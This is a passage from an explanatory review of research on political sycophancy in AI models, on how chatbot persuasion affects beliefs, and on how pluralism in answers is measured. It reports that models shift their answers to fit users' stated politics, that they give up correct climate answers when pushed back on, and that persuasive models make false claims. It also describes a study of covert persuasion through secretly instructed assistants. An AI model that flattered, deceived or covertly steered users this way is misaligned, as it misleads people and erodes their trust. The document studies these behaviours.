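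In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of political signal using POLI-SHIFT, a set of tests covering ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For one test, they wrote 2,700 short user biographies that combined a political ideology with race, gender, age and education, and placed each before a survey question with a five-point answer scale.

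Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the models with public weights. Race, gender, age and education made little difference, so the models were responding far more to stated politics than to demographic stereotypes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 percent of these prompts and failed more often with conservative users. The researchers left it out of the comparison, but Timoneda would count the difference in failure rates as a finding in itself.

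The pattern extends beyond English. Soares and colleagues at the State University of Campinas in Brazil published *LLMs are ideological chameleons* in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. All 21 models in the study adjusted their political answers to the user's ideology, according to *Chatbots políticos* (Acosta, 2026). Macmillan-Scott and colleagues describe the models as moving toward users who had declared their politics, whether left-wing or right-wing.

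A question's wording can also carry a political signal when the model knows nothing about the user. Another POLI-SHIFT test changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale. Answers switched sides in 16.9 percent of pairs for the models with public weights and 4.2 percent for the three commercial models.

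Adding a political assumption to the question, such as the idea that immigration strains public services, had a larger effect, 1.14 points. But some of that is the model responding to what the user brought up. Wording probably has less effect in everyday use than these figures suggest, because the tests paired terms from opposite sides of a debate, while Leung and Urminsky found only a weak link between people's beliefs and how they word their searches.

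These results also don't fully fit the claim that models mainly give way to conservatives. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording and assumptions from the side liberals tend to favour moved answers by 0.74 points, and those from the other side by 0.23. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers moved about equally far in each direction. The large asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found may therefore depend on their survey questions or how they identified the user, and may not hold for political conversations in general.

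### Why the estimates range from tiny to large

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT, as the Princeton researchers did, but found much stronger adaptation. In the study, a language model played users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without stating the users' ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. Depending on the user, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views, whom the chatbots sometimes encouraged to act on their beliefs.

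This conflicts with the Princeton result less than it seems to, because the 60 to 90 percent figure measures how often the answers moved toward the user, not how far. If every answer moved only a twentieth of a point toward the user, every conversation would count as converging, even though no reader could tell the difference.

Converting the gap between users to a percentage of each audit's scale makes some of the other results easier to compare, but the comparison is rough because the scales measure different things.

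| Who asked | Gap between users with opposing views |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT users asking neutral election questions, with memory on | About 3% |
| Invented users with a stated ideology, asking one survey question | 15% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 17% for GPT-6 Luna, 37% for Qwen 3.6 27B |
| Invented users who had explained their views on abortion, when the system took a position | 36% for GPT-5.5, 40% for Grok 4.3, 81% for DeepSeek V4 Flash |
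| Invented users who had explained their views on climate change | Under 2% for four systems, 16% for Grok 4.3 |

Much of the difference between the first row and the next two comes from how much information the assistant had about the user's politics. An invented user states political opinions just before asking the question, while a real user's history may be mostly recipes and spreadsheets, with little about politics. The Princeton participants also didn't choose their own words, so the wording of their questions didn't reveal their views. The 3 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of memory alone, but it leaves out the effects of slanted wording and of opinions that come up during the conversation.

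An opinion and a political label are different signals. A model can agree directly with a user who says that abortion is murder, but if the user says only that they are a Republican, it first has to infer what Republicans think. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests the two signals separately. According to Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, it found that a model can be susceptible to one without being susceptible to the other. Audits that add a label, as Törnberg and Schimmel did, may therefore be a poor guide to conversations in which people express opinions but never mention a party. Such conversations are harder to study, and *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) notes that most research on political sycophancy states the user's ideology explicitly.

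Longer conversations give a model more opportunities to adapt to the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared users who asked for a model's opinion with users who argued for their own, on 38 topics. When users only asked, the rate of sycophancy ranged from 5.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 78.9 percent for Mistral Large 3. When they argued, the rate rose sharply for nearly every model, with Llama 4 Maverick's rising from 34.2 to 94.7 percent. Similarly, Timoneda found that in DeepSeek's replies to the user's opening remarks about abortion, the effect of the user's views roughly tripled between the first remark and the last.

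The audits also used different kinds of questions. Timoneda's users pressed the assistant for its own view, while many of the Princeton questions asked for information. An assistant can avoid taking sides and still change which facts it puts first to suit the user, so a test that looks only for opinions will miss some adaptation. But slant in the choice of facts is likely to be milder than a change from "legal" to "illegal". In the POLI-SHIFT tests, loaded terms usually had more effect on multiple-choice answers, but political assumptions usually had more effect when the model wrote freely, so multiple-choice questions don't always exaggerate adaptation.

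Finally, most audits bypass the products people use. Timoneda tested GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through the interface for software developers, which leaves out some of the instructions and tools in the consumer apps. The Princeton researchers worked through people's own accounts for this reason.

The audits suggest that ChatGPT gives nearly the same answer to an ordinary question whoever asks it, but may give a noticeably more agreeable one to someone who argues about a contested subject for ten minutes. Assistants usually don't adopt the user's position completely. GPT-5.5 offered strong conservatives a compromise on abortion rather than their own position. Similarly, the Financial Times found that assistants gave hardliners more moderate answers even when the assistants had information about their politics. The audits don't show how many people have long political arguments with assistants,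 or whether the differences in answers change anyone's beliefs.

### Climate science and the user who objects

On climate change, Timoneda found that most systems barely changed their answers to suit the user. Answers were scored on a scale where the top score, 10, matched the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored close to 10, and each system's answers to strong sceptics and to people who fully accepted the science were less than 0.2 points apart. Google's Gemma also stayed near the consensus when it took a position, but it took none in almost half of its answers to sceptics.

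Grok was the exception. Its answers averaged 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. Flattery may not fully explain the drop, because answers to users who strongly accepted the science also averaged lower, at 8.35.

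The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that in an earlier test by the campaign group Global Witness, Grok gave climate denial to a user it took to be anti-science, and ChatGPT's answers also varied between users. Neither of the invented users had revealed any beliefs about the climate, according to Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies denial and disinformation* (2025). Grok must have guessed their beliefs from other things they said, as it did when it used a user's views on abortion to guess their views on guns. It told the sceptical user that the climate talks in Brazil were "another big, expensive show for the global elite".

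A study published in November 2026 seems to contradict the finding that most systems hold firm. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that the models answered 90 percent of neutral questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming to be experts, and finally with fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave way and that some agreed with falsehoods, such as the claim that climate change has a bigger cause than carbon dioxide.

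About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This figure doesn't measure how often models changed their answers, since a model that changed 10 answers out of 100 could produce the same figure as one that changed 90.

Both studies can be right, because they applied different kinds of pressure. Timoneda's sceptics explained their views, asked what the assistant thought, and then pressed it to be more direct without saying it was wrong. This moved answers toward the science, by an average of 0.85 points per push for Grok. The UNESCO researchers told a model its correct answer was wrong, which encourages it to apologise and change its answer.

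The questions also differed in difficulty. That humans are warming the planet is probably the best-known fact in climate science, and it appears very often in models' training data. The UNESCO report also covered harder material. Even the strongest models were right only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and users may find it easier to change a model's answer on questions it answers less reliably.

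An assistant should sometimes change its answer when a user objects, because users do catch mistakes. But if a user responds to a correct answer about climate change with only "I don't think that's right", they have given no evidence against it, and an assistant that reverses itself is reacting to their displeasure. Climate sceptics are more likely than other people to object to a correct answer on this subject. An assistant that gives everyone the same first answer could therefore end up giving sceptics a different final answer, even if it knew nothing about their politics beforehand.

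## Do the answers change what people believe, and for how long?

A climate sceptic and an environmentalist could get different answers from the same assistant and both keep their existing beliefs. To find out whether answers change beliefs, researchers have to separate three effects. If Anna asks an assistant about immigration and wages, it could persuade her that she was wrong. It could also reinforce her belief, making her more confident in it. Or it could lean slightly to one side in many conversations over several months, so that she drifts toward a view without ever arguing about it.

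Persuasion is the easiest of the three to study because researchers can pay people to argue with a chatbot and survey them before and after.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

In an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots had more success with the candidate's opponents than with supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes.

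Presidential candidates were a hard test of persuasion because most Americans already had an opinion of Donald Trump. The effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

Hackenburg, Tappin and their team ran a much larger study of policy opinions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds. The average effect, compared with people who had no such conversation, was 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking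 to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift.

Models persuaded people mostly with facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to provide information and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, while models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given the plain instruction. But the extra information was often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o focused on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors probably didn't make it more persuasive, because telling another model to make up information produced more false claims but didn't significantly increase persuasion.

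Giving models information about the user made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied people's initial opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and party as well, but this added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies disagree about whether conversation helps. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, while Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text. The Hackenburg result deserves more weight because the study was larger. On this evidence, an assistant's memory of a user matters more for whether it argues with them at all than for how persuasively it argues.

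A chatbot's reputation can also limit its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to people who held a common misconception and argue for the consensus among economists. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. This is a problem for Williams' hope that assistants will spread expert opinion, since the people furthest from expert opinion may also be the quickest to suspect bias.

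All these experiments measure what happens after a persuasive conversation has begun. In Lin and colleagues' study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). An operator that wanted to influence the public through an ordinary assistant would first have to get people talking about the subject, preferably without revealing its intentions.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

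The best test of slow drift in beliefs is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Everyone had an ordinary version for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group of 1,422 got an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

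The secret instructions let the assistant raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits naturally into many everyday conversations. They measured the outcome by averaging answers to three survey questions about UBI.

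| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the passages that named UBI | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

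The covert effect on the three questions combined was barely statistically significant, in a test that checked only for movement in the intended direction. The 1-point change in support for the payment was not significant, and the true change could be zero or nearly 4 points.

The effect was small partly because UBI rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, or about two per person over eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then gave users in all three groups an economics news story and suggestions for economic topics to discuss, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw UBI mentioned.

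The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions increased the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If those people account for the whole effect, they moved by about 0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations on average, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those expected to give the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

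The covert arguments were also brief, and many had been read well before their effect was measured. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while someone in the covert group might have read their last sentence about UBI three weeks before the survey. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had given the assistant a chance to bring up UBI in the previous 24 hours, and 0.06 among those who had done so in the previous week. Velez and colleagues warn that these subgroups were not random, but the pattern is what we would expect if the effect of each argument faded within days. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

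The difference between 1 point and 21 would therefore probably have shrunk over time. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British study, it would fall from 21 points to about 8 within a month. The researchers planned a second survey after four weeks but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

The covert arguments also had a drawback for the operator. The covert group was slightly more likely than the ordinary group to say that the assistant seemed biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or was trying to persuade them (by 0.13), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their reported trust and actual use did not change measurably.

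### What a patient operator could still do

This experiment is strong evidence against the fear that an operator could quietly change public opinion by inserting a message into conversations about other things. Grok's remarks about South Africa were a clumsy version of this. Velez and colleagues tested a careful version on a favourable topic, and it barely changed anyone's views.

An operator can also wait until users raise a subject themselves and then give them a slanted answer. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this in a pilot study during the first weeks of the project. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health and left out the harms unless the user mentioned them. The other gave a balanced account. Both groups discussed social media,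 so the difference between them measures the effect of the slant.

At first the groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks, and was 0.03 at nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero. One difference lasted longer than most. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the slanted version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A slanted assistant could therefore distort what people think experts believe even after their own views have mostly recovered. However, the pilot was not preregistered, and this was one of five questions.

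These follow-ups give a rough real-world fading rate for the invented illustration of a year of repeated messages. The shifts in the pilot and in the British study faded by roughly 15 to 25 percent a week on average. At that rate, Anna's opinion would stop moving about a fifth of the way to the operator's message. The weekly push in the illustration is still invented, and shifts may fade differently when the message is repeated.

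People may also encounter this influence infrequently. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. At the 5.75 percent rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on such subjects, spread across topics as different as schools and tariffs.

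An eight-week experiment on one policy cannot rule out larger effects from a more ambitious operator. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, but a company could also train a model to be persuasive or control which sources it retrieves. It could also slant answers on many subjects in the same political direction, though outside auditors would have more chances to notice. However, the researchers expect even smaller effects on polarised issues such as abortion, where people hold firmer views.

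The design also could not detect effects that depend on everybody using the same assistant. The researchers assigned assistants to individuals, so most of a participant's friends and colleagues were presumably hearing something else. Even a true effect of 1 point would matter in a close election, since among two million voters it would mean 20,000 more people on one side.

### Agreement and certainty

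So far, studies have mostly tested chatbots that argued against people's views. If assistants mostly agree with their users, we need to know how agreement affects those views. Burn-Murdoch's formula assumes that it has no effect.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found otherwise. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. Conversations with a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People also preferred the sycophantic chatbot and chose it more often. They considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues' participants had noticed slant only when it went against them.

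The experiments also separated two parts of sycophancy that usually occur together. One-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that an assistant could stay warm toward Anna and tell her that her worry about wages is reasonable, but describe the studies on both sides. She might enjoy the conversation as much and come away less overconfident.

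Rathje and colleagues made their chatbots unusually sycophantic or disagreeable, so their results may not apply to ordinary chatbots. A separate experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* partly addresses this objection. Its 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and a chatbot with no special instructions inflated their confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. The puzzle had a right answer and didn't involve party loyalty, so this is only indirect evidence about politics.

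The most detailed evidence concerns people's private lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models said they were not at fault 51 percent of the time.

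The published study includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and the other was not. People who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about a point (25 percent) more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and imagined themselves in it. The effects were larger (62 and 28 percent), probably because people change their minds more easily about an imaginary quarrel than a real one.

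In both experiments, users rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. They rated sycophantic and other answers as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that neither a more neutral tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI prevented the effect. The researchers suspect that sycophantic answers keep people focused on themselves, because those answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

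These results are about how people judged their own conduct, not their politics, and they cover what people said they intended to do right after one conversation. But they resemble Rathje and colleagues' political results. In both, the chatbot gave an incomplete account, and people became surer of themselves and saw no reason to trust the chatbot less.

Much less is known about whether the extra certainty lasts. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks and found that sycophantic AI gradually made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If this also applies to politics, the harm could come less from any single answer than from people losing patience with relatives who disagree with them. However, the study dealt with close relationships,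 and no comparable experiment has tracked political certainty for months.

A small study suggests that the effects on later conversations aren't all bad. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or gave both sides. Those whose chatbot had opposed them were more likely to change their opinions in the discussion, but trusted the chatbot less. Those whose chatbot had supported them used more agreeable language with the next person.

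### Do ordinary conversations bring people together?

Most people who discuss politics with an assistant use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade or flatter them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied how such conversations influence people and whether that influence is desirable. They compared it with the influence of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers the same survey before and after. This let them test whether an assistant moves people in the same direction as informed discussion does, without having to decide which opinions are correct.

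The 4,088 American participants each used one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed a topic from earlier deliberative polls, such as taxes, voting rules or how chatbots should behave, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals, and conversations about them lasted ten minutes on average.

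About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, while people who had talked about travel showed no sign of this. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others. These results are encouraging for those who expect assistants to inform people, but the match with the polls was only a tendency, and much individual movement on a survey is noise.

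The conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the parties had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After conversations with the models, it was 0.03 points wider, indistinguishable from no change. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, but not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

Average opinion can move without the parties converging. If Democrats start at 7 and Republicans at 4, and both move up by half a point, the average rises but the gap is still 3. Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, an assistant that gave everyone the same answer would shrink the gap to 2.4. The experiment found no convergence, which is evidence against his forecast, at least for a single conversation. It also gives little support to the fear that ordinary conversations drive the parties apart.

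Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may explain the difference from the polls, because a model is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. Another experiment shows that a chatbot can quickly stop opposing the person it is debating. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. A comparison group read an opposing statement instead and could search the web.

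The researchers recorded how far each side's rating moved, in either direction, on a five-point scale. People who read the statement moved by an average of 0.75 points and those who debated the chatbot by 0.87, so the debate added very little. The chatbot's rating moved by 1.19 points. When the chatbot had a profile of the user, people moved by 0.93 points and the chatbot by 1.48. The researchers conclude that personalisation increased movement on both sides, but with about 80 people in each group, the difference of 0.06 among the human participants could easily be chance. In just over half of the debates, the gap closed mainly because the chatbot's rating moved towards the person's.

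That result is a problem for operators as well as users. If an instruction to oppose the user wears off within ten minutes of debate, an instruction to promote the operator's position may wear off too, especially with the people who most need persuading. But GPT-4o was notably sycophantic, and newer models may hold their positions better.

A chatbot can reduce hostility between parties even when it doesn't change opinions about policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a Democrat or a Republican and to agree or disagree with the participant. They compared the other combinations with the most familiar one, in which the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party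 and agreed with them.

Beforehand, people felt warmer toward their own party than toward the other by an average of 47.5 points. This gap narrowed most among people who encountered a member of the other party who agreed with them. It ended up 5.3 points smaller than in the comparison group, mostly because they felt warmer toward the other party. Among people who encountered a member of their own party who disagreed with them, the gap was 3.1 points smaller, but mainly because they felt colder toward their own party. People's positions on the issue hardly changed in either case.

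This is compatible with DeliberationBench, which measured differences over policy, not feelings. It may not apply to ordinary assistants, which don't normally claim to belong to a party. Kim and colleagues used the chatbot to test the idea that meeting a person who breaks a party stereotype makes the stereotype less convincing. When they surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, the reductions in hostility were gone. People had also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so few would be likely to seek out another.

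## Measuring which positions an answer contains

Hewitt and colleagues judged assistants by how people's opinions changed after a conversation. Researchers can also check which positions an answer contains and how much space it gives each. Small choices about what to count can change the resulting score a great deal.

### Three meanings of pluralism

People who want assistants to be "pluralistic" may want quite different things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate three of them:

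- Overton pluralism means that an answer presents the whole range of reasonable positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each position as often as some chosen population does.
- Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective when someone asks it to.

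*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents want to expand them broadly (A), 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions (B), and 20 percent want to keep current access for cars (C). An Overton-pluralistic answer presents all three positions. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked 100 times, argues for A about 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. A steerable model, asked to put people with limited mobility first, explains what follows from that priority.

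Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They set aside questions with a correct answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism. If researchers count too many answers as reasonable, a model that includes all of them will create false balance. One remedy is for the model to state how much support each position has.

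Steerability counts as pluralism only if the user requested the perspective. If a model adopts a perspective because it inferred the user's politics, that is sycophancy. Researchers can't always distinguish the two by testing a model from the outside, as with the political labels that Törnberg and Schimmel added to their questions.

### From a question to a score

Researchers measure the positions in an answer by choosing questions on which people reasonably disagree and listing the positions people hold on each. Human raters or an AI judge then mark which of these positions the answer states, and researchers turn the marks into a score.

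Suppose an answer about car-free streets gives A 70 percent of its space, B 30 percent and C none. The simplest score is coverage, the fraction of the listed positions that the answer includes:

coverage = 2/3 ≈ 67 percent

This treats every position alike, however few people hold it. Weighting each position by its supporters gives

coverage weighted by people = 50 + 30 = 80 percent

Neither score takes account of how much space each position gets. Total variation distance does, by comparing the answer's shares with the population's:

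distance = ½ × (|0.70 − 0.50| + |0.30 − 0.30| + |0 − 0.20|) = 0.20

A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap. Here, 0.20 means a fifth of the answer would have to change from A to C to match public opinion.

| Answer | Space for A, B and C | Coverage | Weighted by people | Distance from public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 of 3 | 50% | 0.50 |
| The example above | 70%, 30%, 0% | 2 of 3 | 80% | 0.20 |
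| Equal space | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Proportional | 50%, 30%, 20% | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Padded, with 20% for a position nobody holds | 40%, 25%, 15% | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.20 |

The padded answer is as far from public opinion as the one that omits C, because a fifth of it is about a view with no supporters. Coverage doesn't measure this, so the padded answer still has perfect coverage. The distance depends on whose opinions the answer is supposed to match, which is a separate decision.

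### Perfect totals from one-sided answers

Distributional pluralism describes a model's answers taken together, so a model can achieve it without telling anybody about more than one position. Suppose an assistant answers 100 people, arguing only for A to 50 of them, only for B to 30 and only for C to 20. Together, these answers cover all three positions and match public opinion exactly, so their distance from it is 0. But each answer covers only one position, and the average distance between an individual answer and public opinion is 0.62.

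The pooled score also doesn't depend on who gets which answer. If the assistant chooses at random, about 62 of the 100 people will hear a view other than their own. If it tells each person what they already believe, like the mirror in the earlier example, nobody will hear a different view.

A population-wide match can hide other errors too. In an invented case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one group choose an option that only 20 percent of the other choose. A model playing members of each group swaps the two rates. Its distance from the whole population is 0, because it chooses the option in half of its answers, the same share as in the population, but its distance from each group is 0.6. Scoring each group separately exposes this mistake, but it would not expose the mirror, which gives every group exactly the opinions that group holds. Researchers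 have to score individual answers to find the mirror.

### From survey questions to written answers

Early tests measured only how closely models' answers matched survey responses. OpinionQA, from 2023, compares language models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of demographic groups. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) reports that the original OpinionQA study found substantial discrepancies. GlobalOpinionQA extended the method to other countries and revealed a Western slant in models' answers.

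Some researchers still use these tests to check whether a model can reproduce a population's shares. *Demographic Pluralism* (September 2026) uses a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs. But a survey supplies the positions in advance, so it can't show which ones a model would mention or omit in its own words. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that models are generally better at reporting how opinion divides in a population than at reproducing that division in their own answers. For example, a model may correctly report that 20 percent of residents hold C but never mention C when it answers the question itself.

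Researchers began to score written answers in 2024. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used software to detect whether an answer implied certain values, and asked people and GPT-4 which of two answers was more pluralistic. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used GPT-4 to label the stances in answers, and counted how often an answer to a yes-or-no question included both sides. Neither method identifies the positions people hold on a particular question, and many disputes have more than two sides.

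Newer tests take the positions from what people write. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), for example, uses software to group similar sentences from human book reviews, then groups reviews that combine the same kinds of sentence into shared perspectives. The method scores both how many of these perspectives the AI-written reviews cover and how far their distribution is from that of the human reviews. Such work is still uncommon. Wu and Bodhwani examined 70 works available by October 2026 and found 29 that stated both a goal and a group of people to measure it against. Only four of those 29 tested coverage of a range of views.

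### Asking people whether an answer represents them

The most direct test of coverage is OvertonBench, described in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues built it with 1,208 Americans, a sample representative in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of its 60 questions, 15 cover political subjects such as climate policy and free speech, and 45 cover broader values in areas such as religion, work and family life.

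For each of three questions, participants wrote down their own view, then read answers from eight models and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software grouped people who had voted similarly, and each group counted as one position. A model covered a position if that group gave its answer an average rating of at least 4, meaning "mostly represented".

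On gun control, this procedure found six positions. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5 percent wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms. An answer that represented only these two positions would have 33 percent coverage (2 of 6), but about 66 percent if each position were weighted by the share of participants who held it.

The eight models averaged 0.39 for coverage, ranging from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. All of them date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are now well behind the best models. The average weighted by people was 0.48. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52 on the weighted measure, and only DeepSeek V3, at 0.53, did better.

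OvertonBench measures whether people feel well represented, which is a stricter test than whether an answer mentions their position, so these scores do not mean that the answers left out 61 percent of positions. Someone who favours C may read a fair paragraph about it, notice that the other two paragraphs support A and B, and give the answer a 3. If people who favour A and B also give it a 3, the answer counts as covering none of the three positions, even though it mentions them all. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it.

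Counting a position as covered when any of the eight models covers it raises coverage from 0.39 to 0.69. This gives some support to asking several assistants, though part of the gain is probably luck, because each group had eight chances to give a high average rating.

The choice of questions also affects the ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions (0.358) but the second lowest on the questions about values. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest coverage on the political questions (0.219) but the highest on values (0.492). A single "pluralism" score would hide this reversal, so the score on the political questions alone is a better measure of how an assistant handles politics.

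### Taking positions from Reddit

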